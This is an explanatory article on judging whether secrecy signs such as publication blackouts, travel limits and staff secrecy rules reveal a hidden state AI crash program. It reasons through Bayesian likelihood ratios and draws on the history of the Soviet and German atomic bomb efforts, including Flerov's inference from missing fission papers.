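# Secrecy as Evidence of a Hidden National AI Crash Program

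## What counts as a sign of a hidden program, and how to weigh it

A hidden crash program is an urgent, heavily funded state effort whose existence or true aim the state conceals. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, the American effort that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Secret work on that scale takes scientists out of public life, and outsiders sometimes notice. In the early 1940s, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred that the Americans had a bomb project because papers on fission had stopped appearing. Some researchers now worry about a similar effort in artificial intelligence (AI). Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, counts "a secret Manhattan Project for ASI" (artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people) among the threats that an international halt to AI development would have to detect.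 Reports since 2025 of travel limits on AI researchers in China have given the question some urgency.

A *secrecy signature* is an observable change in openness that may point to a hidden program. Governments and companies keep secrets for many reasons, so a signature proves little by itself. Observers need a way to judge how much a given signature should change their belief that such a program exists.

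### Existence, capability and purpose

A hidden program must be directed by the state, and that needs a clear definition because governments already fund, regulate and buy from AI companies. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which reports on a forecasting workshop, counts a project as government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop developing the model and also acquires the finished model. Under this strict test, a law that only required companies to hand over a copy of certain models would not make their projects government-led. The program must also be concealed. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of security at American AI laboratories, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI. If Congress debated and funded such a project in public, it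 would be a crash program but not a hidden one, and nobody would need to infer its existence from missing papers.

An observer of a suspected program wants to know whether it exists, how capable its systems are and what it is for. Missing papers bear mainly on whether it exists. They reveal little about capability, since a laboratory may stop publishing after a failure as well as after a breakthrough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that systems a developer keeps secret and uses only internally are harder to assess than systems in outside use. Purpose is even harder to determine. A closed state laboratory might be building cyberweapons, defending against someone else's, or attempting superintelligence, and any of these would call for discreet staff and a guarded building. An observer who has shown that a state is hiding something therefore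 needs separate evidence that it is hiding the program they fear.

### The four signs

A *publication blackout* occurs when people who had been publishing on a subject suddenly stop. The observer needs a list of those people from before the stop, because total output can hold steady even when the leading authors stop publishing. A convincing blackout would cover several institutions at once, affect one topic much more than neighboring ones, and have no ordinary explanation, such as a change of fashion or a move to a company that never publishes. The publication records are public, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyzes scientific literature for nuclear safeguards. Scher thinks the practice would adapt easily to AI. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, so the list would be long but manageable.

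*Travel limits* range from informal requests to stay home, to rules that require approval from an employer or ministry, to *exit bans*, which are official orders that stop a named person from leaving the country. Outside observers may see speakers withdraw from conferences, visiting posts go unfilled, and video talks replace visits. A refused visa would look the same, so a pattern across many people counts for more than any one absence.

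*Secrecy rules for staff* include security clearances, long nondisclosure duties and bans on naming one's employer. These rules are hard to observe because they may themselves be secret. An outsider might see job advertisements that require a clearance, or notice that former colleagues have stopped describing their work. *Security hardening* makes a laboratory harder to spy on, steal from or sabotage, through measures such as guarded sites, isolated computer networks and background checks. It can leave traces in building work and purchases. Governments announce some hardening, which suggests that it is a poor marker of things they want to hide.

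### Why secrecy is ambiguous

When a laboratory tells its engineers to stop publishing, the order reads the same whatever the reason. The laboratory may want to protect a trade secret or keep rivals from learning which engineers to hire away. It may also have caught a spy, or a ministry may have put it to work on a weapon.

AI developers today have many ordinary motives for secrecy. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Mahmood described American companies' complaints about "distillation attacks", in which a Chinese firm queries an American model in bulk through fraudulent accounts and trains its own model on the answers. A developer that fears imitation has a commercial reason to reveal less. Spying is another motive. *America's Superintelligence Project* judges that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated",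 meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered a warning that even the most advanced data centers under construction are probably vulnerable to sabotage and model theft. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and test them in a government facility. An analyst in Beijing who saw that facility being built would see tighter security and clear state involvement, though the purpose would be to stop theft.

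Intelligence analysts have long faced this ambiguity. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) gives the example that a state might recall its diplomats or put its forces on alert either because it intends hostilities or because it hopes to prevent them.

### Why agencies run risky projects in secret

These motives all concern outsiders, but Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, add one that operates inside the government. They distinguish *external secrecy*, which keeps information from foreign rivals, from *internal secrecy*, which keeps it from colleagues, overseers and even superiors. Agencies need some internal secrecy to maintain external secrecy, because it limits how many people can leak information. Joseph and Poznansky argue that internal secrecy also lets agencies start projects that an open institution would refuse.

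The model has a researcher and a manager. A novel idea needs a pilot study, which has a political cost *k* (from wasted money or unethical experiments, for example), and then a decision to deploy, which has a further cost *c*. Whoever authorizes a step bears its full cost if things go wrong, while the other person bears only a fraction *x* of it. Let λ be the chance, judged beforehand, that the pilot turns out well enough for the manager to deploy, and let *V* be the expected benefit if it does. In an open institution, the manager must approve the pilot and then the deployment, and refuses the pilot if λ(*V* − *c*) is less than *k*. A researcher working in secret bears the full cost of the pilot but only a fraction of the deployment cost, and goes ahead if λ(*V* − *xc*) is more than *k*.

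In an invented example with *k* = 1, *c* = 4, *V* = 6 and *x* = 0.25, the manager wants at least a 50% chance of a good pilot, while the researcher accepts 20%. Ideas between those figures get a trial only in secret, even though the two people have identical costs and goals. The manager may also choose not to look even when looking is free, because a manager who learns the details has to stop the project or share fully in the blame, while staying ignorant keeps the chance of a success.

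Joseph and Poznansky illustrate this with two CIA programs. In MKULTRA, a search for methods of mind control that began in 1953, the chemist Sidney Gottlieb had LSD given to people without their knowledge. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, exempted the initial $300,000 from financial controls and passed up several chances to ask what Gottlieb was doing. CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, began as an Air Force project whose civilian head would not allow even a mock-up without prior approval. Its backers then planned to restart it covertly under the CIA.

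The evidence is only suggestive. Gottlieb never explained why he kept the details from his managers, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 changed official thinking about satellites so much that Joseph and Poznansky treat what followed as a separate case. The argument also fits small pilot studies better than crash programs, which already have funding. Still, it should change how an observer interprets a closed laboratory. The model predicts that agencies reject a larger share of ideas after secret research than after open research, so secrecy is compatible with an unlikely idea that will fail. A senior official's sincere denial is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the official may have deliberately avoided finding out.

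### Base rates and likelihood ratios

If a sign fits several explanations, the useful question is how much better it fits one than another. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described how CIA analysts had tested a rule for this. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard result in probability for updating a belief on new evidence:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

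The prior odds express the belief before the new evidence. They should start from the *base rate*, which is how common hidden programs are in comparable situations. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the sign if there is a hidden program, divided by its probability if there is none. Zlotnick's example is a report that foreign troops have moved to a border. An analyst who thinks such a move is twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not assigns a ratio of 2/1, which doubles the odds of war. The analysts in the CIA tests judged only the ratios, and a computer updated the odds after each item. Zlotnick saw an advantage in this division of labor, because analysts who judge only how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis have no earlier verdict to defend.

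The numbers in this example are invented. An observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival state has a hidden AI program, which is odds of 1 to 19. The state then restricts its researchers' travel. The observer thinks the probability of such limits is 0.9 if there is a program and 0.6 if there is none, because a state worried about spies or emigration would impose them anyway. Multiplying the original odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 gives new odds of 1.5 to 19, or a probability of about 7%. A publication blackout might have a probability of 0.6 with a program and 0.03 without one. That ratio is 20, which would raise the original 5% to about 51%.

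The arithmetic is easier to see as a count. Take 2,000 imaginary states in this position, of which 100 have a program.

| Observation | States with a program (of 100) | States without one (of 1,900) | Chance of a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel limits | 90 | 1,140 | about 7% |
| Publication blackout | 60 | 57 | about 51% |
| No blackout | 40 | 1,843 | about 2% |

Travel limits accompany nine in ten programs, but they are almost worthless as evidence because so many states without a program impose them too. Schweitzer worked through a similar case for the CIA in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, in which an Israeli minister had described the economy as one of war and scarcity. Schweitzer's illustrative analyst gave that remark a probability of 99% if Israel was planning to attack Syria and 80% if it was not, which raised the chance of an attack from 10% to only 12%.

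The last row of the table shows that a missing sign is also evidence. If a program would probably cause a blackout, continued publication should lower suspicion, in this case from 5% to about 2%. Analysts tend to overlook this because reports seldom describe what didn't happen. Schweitzer's remedy was to add an explicit item for the probability, under each hypothesis, that *only* the observed events would occur.

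An observer can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is the conclusion that a hidden program exists when it does not, and a *missed program* is the reverse. By the same count, an observer who raised the alarm at every blackout would produce 57 false alarms and miss 40 programs. One who raised it at every travel limit would miss only 10 programs but produce 1,140 false alarms. The choice between these policies depends on how much harm each error does, which the counts don't measure, so two analysts may agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether to warn. Zlotnick noted that warning methods are hard to test because the status quo usually holds, so a method can look good for years by never predicting a surprise.

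People routinely ignore the base rate. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on software that detects AI-written text, observes that most readers would take a detector's "98%" to mean a 98% chance that a machine wrote the essay. In the paper's illustrative example, which accounts for the base rate, a positive result is right only about 16% of the time.

Nobody knows the base rate for hidden AI programs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the size of the risk from secret projects as an open question. The forecasting workshop in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* shows how uncertain informed forecasters can be even on an easier problem. Its eleven forecasters and policy experts gave a 34% chance that a US government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that such a system first appears in the United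 States by 2035. Their average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%, and three hours of structured discussion hardly changed their forecasts. They were forecasting government leadership, open or secret, so 34% cannot be used as the prior for a hidden program. But uncertainty that wide about the prior would greatly affect the conclusion. With the invented blackout ratio of 20, a prior of 1% becomes 17%, and a prior of 20% becomes 83%.

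### When the signs share a cause

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for travel limits and a blackout is valid only if the two signs are *conditionally independent*. This means that among states with a program, travel limits make a blackout neither more nor less likely, and the same holds among states without one. If so, the combined ratio would be 1.5 × 20 = 30, which would raise the probability of a program from 5% to about 61%.

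Security measures tend to be introduced together. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that each of the four signs is three times as likely with a hidden program as without. If the signs were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give 81 and raise the 5% probability to 81%. But suppose that a single security order produces all four signs, that nothing else does, and that states with a program issue such orders three times as often as states without. The four signs then count as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 3, which raises the probability to only about 14%.

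Zlotnick describes the same trap in a military crisis. By the time a large state masses troops on a small neighbor's border, its threats and propaganda have already ruled out peaceful intentions. The remaining alternatives are invasion and extreme pressure short of invasion. Troop movements fit both about equally well, so their likelihood ratio is near 1 at the time, even if they look damning in hindsight. Similarly, an AI researcher's canceled trip is little evidence of a hidden program once the researcher's country is known to be running a general campaign against spies. When analysts thought two items of evidence overlapped, Schweitzer asked them to rate only one.

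Signs that depend on each other can also be stronger evidence together than their separate strengths would suggest. A company can stop its staff from publishing, but it cannot bar them from leaving the country. If the same few people stopped publishing and were also banned from leaving, it would be hard to explain both by commercial motives alone. Even then, the combination would be better evidence of state involvement than of a crash program.

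### Suppressed and staged signs

The calculation so far assumes the state doesn't respond to being watched. A state that expects others to count papers can keep papers appearing, for example by releasing old results or leaving a few well-known authors in public view. If this cuts the probability of a blackout under a program from 0.6 to 0.1, the observer will probably see no blackout even if a program exists. A blackout would raise the probability of a program from 5% to only about 15%, and continued publication would lower it only to 4.7%, which is little reassurance.

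Staging changes the other half of the ratio, the probability of seeing the sign without a program. A state without a program might bluff to make rivals believe it has one, and each bluff raises that probability. If the probability of a blackout without a program rose from 0.03 to 0.1, the original 51% would fall to 24%. States can also use cover stories to hide real programs. Joseph and Poznansky recount that the plan to save CORONA included a public announcement that the Air Force had canceled its satellite in favor of a scientific one, while the real project sped up in secret. *Strategic Surprise* (2026) gives the example of Russia disguising its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as training exercises.

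Fakes are also becoming easier to produce. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, warns that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to create convincing false material that misleads Western analysts and makes open sources less useful to them. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, expects AI to fill the information environment with noise and disinformation, and concludes that human spies will matter more as a result. The four signs differ in how easily a state can fake them. A rumor of an exit ban is easy to plant. A real blackout requires productive scientists to stop publishing for as long as the bluff lasts, and a state that conceals a program by letting those scientists publish has to decide what it is willing to reveal.

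## 1939–1945: the missing fission papers and what Soviet physicists inferred

The papers that Flerov found missing were about fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, into two lighter ones. Physicists in Germany, Denmark and Sweden discovered it in December 1938. A neutron, an uncharged particle found in nuclei, can trigger the split, which releases energy. If each split also releases enough new neutrons, they can split more nuclei in a *chain reaction*. A reactor keeps this reaction steady, while a bomb lets it grow uncontrolled. In early 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons each fission released, so nobody knew whether a reactor or a bomb was possible.

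### Szilard's failed pact

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists to keep the answer secret. He had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, and in 1935 he had proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs his efforts to bring this about from letters, cables and interviews.

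In January 1939 Szilard argued for secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming the danger was real. On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris, that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot too, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. No cable had arrived when Joliot's team reported in *Nature* in March that fission releases neutrons.

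The Columbia group had by then found the same thing. It sent its papers to the American journal *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi, who disliked the idea, to ask the journal to hold the papers back. When news of the French publication arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the most important number, how many neutrons each fission releases.

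On March 31 Szilard's circle cabled Paris a detailed plan to let scientists keep discoveries secret without losing credit for them. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, which would fix the date of each claim, but the journals would delay printing until everyone was sure that publication would do no harm. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its future results, and Szilard's circle brought in the editor of *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

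Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would honor an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, and a garbled American press release had convinced them that the Washington group had already announced the discovery. On April 22 *Nature* published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in both Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

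So one laboratory's refusal was enough to break the pact. Ambitious researchers in a field will not all stop publishing by voluntary agreement unless nearly all of them have a strong reason, so for an outside observer, a complete halt in publication needs more explanation than a few missing papers.

### Censorship without a government

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission and on anything else of possible military use. American and Soviet scientists kept publishing. The US government had set up a committee on uranium, but it left secrecy to the physicists. At a meeting on April 27, 1940, Szilard got only an admiral's suggestion that the scientists might censor themselves as they felt necessary. Szilard had already held back a paper of his own, and that spring he pressed his colleagues to do the same.

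| Work, 1940 | What it showed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's reactor calculations | A reactor had a good chance of working | Szilard asked *Physical Review* to delay it |
| Herbert Anderson's doctoral thesis | How uranium absorbs neutrons | Anderson held it back when it was already in proof |
| Anderson and Fermi's measurement on carbon | Carbon absorbs almost no neutrons | Fermi kept it secret after a senior colleague asked him to |
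| Louis Turner's paper on uranium-238 | A reactor could make a new element, later named plutonium, that should also undergo fission | Turner asked *Physical Review* to delay it |
| Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's letter | The first step in making plutonium | *Physical Review* published it on June 15 |

McMillan and Abelson had not seen what their result had to do with fission. Their letter brought protests from as far away as Britain, which helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, restrict such publications. Breit chaired a new subcommittee on uranium publications at the National Research Council. On his own initiative, he had begun writing to journal editors around the start of June, asking them to send him any paper related to fission. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and restricted the others to a small number of researchers.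 Authors would eventually see their work in print with its original date. The editors agreed. France was collapsing, and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, who would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier, told Breit that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publications on fission.

One of the withheld results was an American measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. This mattered because most reactors need a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Soviet physicists lacked the figure too. *Kurchatov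 Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) describes a 1940 conference at which the physicist Igor Kurchatov reviewed the ways to achieve a chain reaction. He included carbon among the possible materials, provided it turned out to absorb few enough neutrons.

Other important results were already public. David Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, gives an example in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in England, had published a method for calculating *critical mass*, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, though he wondered at the time whether he should. In 1941 the Soviet physicists Yakov Zel'dovich and Yulii Khariton used his method to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material.

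Breit's censorship also began well before there was an American crash program to conceal. Physicists ran it without the government, and their main motive was fear of a German bomb. Holloway recounts that President Roosevelt did not approve a serious investigation of an American bomb until October 1941. A Soviet reader who noticed the silence in the summer of 1940 and inferred an urgent state project would therefore have been wrong, though by 1942 the same conclusion was much closer to the truth. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, describes how the scientists' own scheme soon gave way to the formal secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

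### What Flerov noticed

Flerov had a personal reason to read the American journals closely. In 1940, when he was 27 and working under Kurchatov in Leningrad, he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered *spontaneous fission*, in which uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. They repeated the experiment at night in a Moscow metro station to rule out cosmic rays as the cause. *Physical Review* published their notice that summer, and any laboratory working on fission had good reason to follow it up.

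No American response appeared. Ptak, a dealer in old science books, quotes Igor Golovin, a member of Kurchatov's team, as saying that this "complete lack of any American response" helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. The quotation is third-hand, through a book by the American physicist Herbert York, but the timing fits. The notice came out just after Breit began collecting American papers on fission, so any reply would have had to pass through his committee.

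Flerov's own recollections give the fullest account of what he did next. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), where he later ran a laboratory, quotes them at length in *Учёные ОИЯИ в Великой Отечественной войне*, a lecture on its scientists' wartime lives. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, he volunteered, and the air force sent him to Yoshkar-Ola to learn to service dive bombers. He pestered his superiors for leave, which he spent shivering in a reading room and working on chain reactions. In November he wrote to his old institute, by then in Kazan, urging it to resume uranium research at once. He also wrote a first letter to Stalin, which had no effect.

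The institute invited him to speak, and on December 20, 1941, he presented his calculations in Kazan to leading members of the Academy of Sciences, including the physicists Abram Ioffe and Pyotr Kapitsa. They told him the matter was serious but would take far too many people and too much money in wartime. While in Kazan, he looked through the English-language physics journals for any mention of spontaneous fission. He found none, though he didn't have long to search.

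Early in 1942 Flerov's squadron moved to Voronezh, where the university library had stayed behind and still had American physics journals. He hoped to find new papers on fission and replies to his own, but found neither. By his later account, he reasoned that foreigners had not merely overlooked his discovery, because fission papers had come out steadily before the war and now the whole subject had disappeared. The war in Europe could explain the absence of British and French authors, but the Americans were missing too. He concluded that someone had stopped publication. According to a biographical entry, *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he inferred that the work had become a military secret and that foreign countries were therefore building an atomic bomb.

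That last step was the weakest. Censorship showed that somebody thought fission had military importance, but it didn't show that a state was spending heavily on a bomb. Breit's committee proves that censorship can happen without such spending. Flerov was also convinced of the danger before he reached Voronezh. He had already sent his first letter to Stalin and given his talk in Kazan, so the missing papers strengthened a campaign he had already begun.

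That spring he sent Kurchatov a draft article that proposed setting off an explosion by driving together, at high speed, two hemispheres of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily. He also wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science at the State Defense Committee, the body that ran the Soviet war effort. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin again. He warned that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work, according to a partial translation in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The museum adds that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

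The documentary evidence for this story is weak. According to JINR, the originals of both letters to Stalin are lost. A draft of the second survives, but Flerov also reconstructed its text from memory in late 1988 and said he wrote it in Yoshkar-Ola, although he had left the town months before April 1942. German Goncharov, a weapons physicist who turned to the history of the Soviet bomb, published a paper in 2000 about distorted versions of the letters. The central claim predates the 1988 reconstruction. In *Georgii Nikolaevich Flerov (on his seventieth birthday)*, Zel'dovich, Oganesyan and colleagues (1983) wrote that he noticed a vigorous flow of fission papers had dried up, though they may well have heard this from Flerov himself. Popular versions are less accurate. One by the Linda Hall Library says he searched *Physical Review Letters*, which did not yet exist.

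### Did the letter start the Soviet project?

In February 1941, the physicist Viktor Maslov urged the defense commissar to start a military nuclear program, despite strong criticism from leading Moscow scientists. His appeal survives as *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*. Soviet officials had therefore heard the idea before the events of the popular story, in which a young lieutenant notices a gap in the journals and writes to Stalin, and Stalin orders a bomb.

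Soviet intelligence also had much better evidence than missing papers. In 1940 the British government asked a group of six physicists, the MAUD committee, whether a uranium bomb was feasible. In July 1941 the committee reported that it was, and that it would take about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and two to three years of work. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in London, passed on the report, which reached Moscow in October 1941. According to Holloway, nobody acted on it, because the German army was advancing on Moscow and a weapon three years away was not urgent. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and much of Soviet intelligence, also suspected a trap, because the material from Cairncross and his fellow spies seemed too good to be genuine.

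Soviet physicists could have helped Beria judge the report. The British figure of 25 pounds is about 11 kilograms, very close to the 10 that Zel'dovich and Khariton had calculated on their own. But Kurchatov did not see the report until October or November 1942, about a year after it arrived. He then wrote that very good physicists had clearly produced it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. The delay resulted from what Joseph and Poznansky call internal secrecy, since the people who held the document did not talk to those who could check it.

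The report gave a mass and a schedule and still could not start a project, so a junior officer's deduction from missing journal papers probably could not have started one alone. But his deduction did not depend on spies. Although British intelligence might have planted a false report on Cairncross, it could hardly have kept American physicists from publishing in their own journals for two years to support the deception. The officer's letter would therefore have given anyone who had both documents good reason to trust the report more. No evidence shows that anyone in Moscow compared them.

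According to Holloway, Stalin acted because of information about German work on a bomb that reached him by a different route. On September 28, 1942, he signed a detailed directive, drafted by Ioffe, ordering the Academy of Sciences to resume research on uranium and to report by April 1, 1943, on whether a bomb was possible. Kovalchuk and colleagues add that Beria prepared a memorandum for Stalin that autumn, based on a long analysis by his head of foreign intelligence.

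The main evidence that the letters had some influence is Kaftanov's recollection, in an article published in 1985, that they were one of the essential factors in the government's decision. He was describing his own part in events more than forty years earlier, but other evidence supports him to a degree. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Дьяков and Гуревич, 2013), a history from Flerov's old institute, confirms that one letter reached Kaftanov. He had visited the Berlin laboratory where Otto Hahn discovered fission, so he understood the subject of Flerov's letter. The same history dates the first government decisions to May 1942, and on June 5 an official commission agreed to recall Flerov from the army. Those dates come soon after the April letter and well before Stalin's directive. They suggest that the letters helped to renew some officials' interest in uranium, and the letters may also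 have helped to secure Flerov's recall.

Historians divide the credit differently. A review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books accepts that Flerov's inference was right but finds it unclear whether his letter would have made a difference by itself. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's new interest to intelligence reports of British and American efforts. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that Kurchatov founded, credit scientists and intelligence officers together. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), Holloway described a bitter dispute in Russia over whether scientists or spies had done more for the Soviet bomb. The underlying question was whether Russia could make such advances itself or had to take them from the West. A physicist who deduced the American secret in a library is appealing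 evidence that Russia could make them itself, which is a reason to treat the more dramatic versions of the story with some suspicion.

Whatever prompted the directive, the hidden program that followed was still too small to be a crash program. Kurchatov's Laboratory No. 2 opened in April 1943 with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 rubles. In 1944 it had about 100 people, including support staff, and as late as May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people.

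The Soviet crash program began after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. On August 20 Stalin set up a special committee to run it, and he later told Kurchatov to spare no expense. At that point the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough uranium. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction. It took a public demonstration that the bomb worked to prompt an effort on this scale, which neither Flerov's letter nor the stolen British report had done.

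### Why this silence was informative

Flerov read the silence correctly in one respect, since the United States was secretly pursuing a bomb by 1942. He had an advantage that few observers of a closed field have, because nuclear physics was small enough for a diligent reader to know the whole literature. When Joliot's team measured the neutrons from fission, they thought scientists everywhere were working on the question, but Weart found only one other group, at Columbia, doing a similar experiment.

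Soviet physicists knew the fission literature from before the blackout. According to D'yakov and Gurevich, a review of the fission problem by Zel'dovich and Khariton cited almost all the main papers by the prominent people in the field. The review therefore provided the list of names an observer would need to notice who later stopped publishing. But the list had a serious gap. It omitted J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had written more than ten papers on nuclear theory and went on to direct the laboratory that designed the American bomb, so someone who tracked only the listed researchers would not have noticed what became of him.

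The stop was also abrupt. Дьяков and Гуревич date it to the middle of 1940 and Kovalchuk and colleagues to the end of the year, a difference that papers already in press might explain. Either date is within two years of the discovery of fission, when the subject was exciting enough to make the newspapers, so physicists had plainly not lost interest. Flerov also knew which experiments ought to come next. A reader without his training would have seen an issue full of other physics and not noticed that anything was missing.

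Soviet journals show how the same reasoning could have failed. Soviet fission research largely stopped after the German invasion. Kurchatov spent the second half of 1941 protecting warships from magnetic mines. In 1941 Zel'dovich and Khariton sent a journal the second part of another review, which included a correct estimate of the critical mass, but it did not appear until 1983. An American physicist who looked for new Soviet fission papers in early 1942 would have found that the leading authors had stopped publishing, and might have inferred a Soviet bomb project. There was no such project, and the authors had moved to other war work.

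Flerov's inference was safer because the American papers had disappeared while the United States was still at peace. Until December 1941 the country had not mobilized its scientists on the scale that Britain and the Soviet Union had, so the gap was harder to explain innocently and the likelihood ratio was higher. If American physicists had stopped publishing only after Pearl Harbor, he could have inferred much less from the gap.

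He drew the same conclusion about foreign countries in general, and he feared Germany most. In his recollections for JINR, he said that at the end of 1941 it had seemed to him that if anyone could build a bomb, it would be the Germans, not the Americans, British or French. Germany had a great tradition in physics, a powerful industry, uranium and heavy water. Its physicists had been withholding fission papers since September 1939, months longer than the Americans, and they had a uranium project under the army. But Germany never turned that project into a crash program, even though its silence looked much like the American one.

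## 1941–2003: secrecy read rightly, missed and misread, from Germany to Iraq

Rudolf Peierls, whose method for calculating critical mass Zel'dovich and Khariton had used, spent part of the war in England trying to find out whether Germany was building a bomb. He had good reason to worry, because in March 1940 he and Otto Frisch, another refugee physicist, had written the first clear explanation of how a uranium bomb could work, and many of their teachers had also taught the physicists who stayed in Germany. Those physicists had largely stopped publishing on fission when the war began, so Peierls looked for signs of where they were and what they were doing.

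### Peierls and the lecture lists

In a recording from the American Institute of Physics, Peierls recalled that British intelligence officers asked him, through an intermediary, how to find out what the Germans were doing. He suggested checking whether certain physicists were away from their universities or had many visitors, and he wrote out a list of names that began with Werner Heisenberg. The officers replied that Heisenberg was a peculiar choice, because he had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record of him leaving Britain. Peierls was horrified and decided to do some intelligence work of his own, although the service later improved.

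Each semester the journal *Physikalische Zeitschrift* printed a list of the physics lectures at every German university. Peierls thought the lists were hard to fake, because people at a university would notice if the journal announced a lecturer who wasn't there. He found nearly all the German physicists teaching their normal subjects in their normal places. A similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, and not only because of atomic research.

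That comparison made the lists useful because full posts were hard to reconcile with a crash program that needed the same people. Empty posts would have been weak evidence for Peierls, since radar work or military service could also have emptied them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lists this full had a 5% chance of appearing if Germany had a crash program and a 50% chance if it had none. The likelihood ratio would be 0.1, and an observer who started at even odds would end with about a 9% probability that the program existed.

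A few people did not fit the pattern. Heisenberg was not lecturing. A student at his university, Leipzig, published what was obviously a thesis on a subject that would have interested Heisenberg, but thanked a different physicist. When he did give a formal lecture, in Vienna, it contained nothing new. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg "was up to something". Peierls also found Karl Wirtz among the people summarizing papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation for an abstracting journal. He compiled a list of people who were probably involved, though he missed some. His main impression was of "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

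*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) describes two British surveys that support this reading. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who worked with Peierls, examined a German paper of November 1941 on the energy needed to separate isotopes. He saw no attempt to apply the calculations to a large plant, though he warned that the paper might be a "blind". In August 1942 he and Peierls reviewed about six months of German literature and found mostly minor work.

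Peierls was right about the scale. Popp and colleagues put the wartime German nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, against $2 billion for the Manhattan Project. Germany produced about 13,700 kilograms of uranium metal during the whole war, while a single low-power American reactor held 100,000. German scientists knew from McMillan and Abelson's 1940 letter that a reactor could make a new bomb material, but an army report of February 1942 shows that they had done nothing to pursue it. Popp and colleagues also argue that the German measurement of carbon, which historians have long called a mistake, was accurate for the impure graphite that Germany had. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* judges the scientists' efforts more favorably, but all these historians agree that the German state never began a large-scale bomb program. Heisenberg and Wirtz both worked on the small project that did exist,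 so Peierls was also right to treat them as exceptions.

The rest of the German literature supported the same conclusion. According to Popp and colleagues, German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. Heisenberg and Otto Hahn were among the contributors, and a bomb project would almost certainly have needed some of them. Soviet scientists concluded from Heisenberg's wartime book on cosmic rays that Germany was not working on a bomb.

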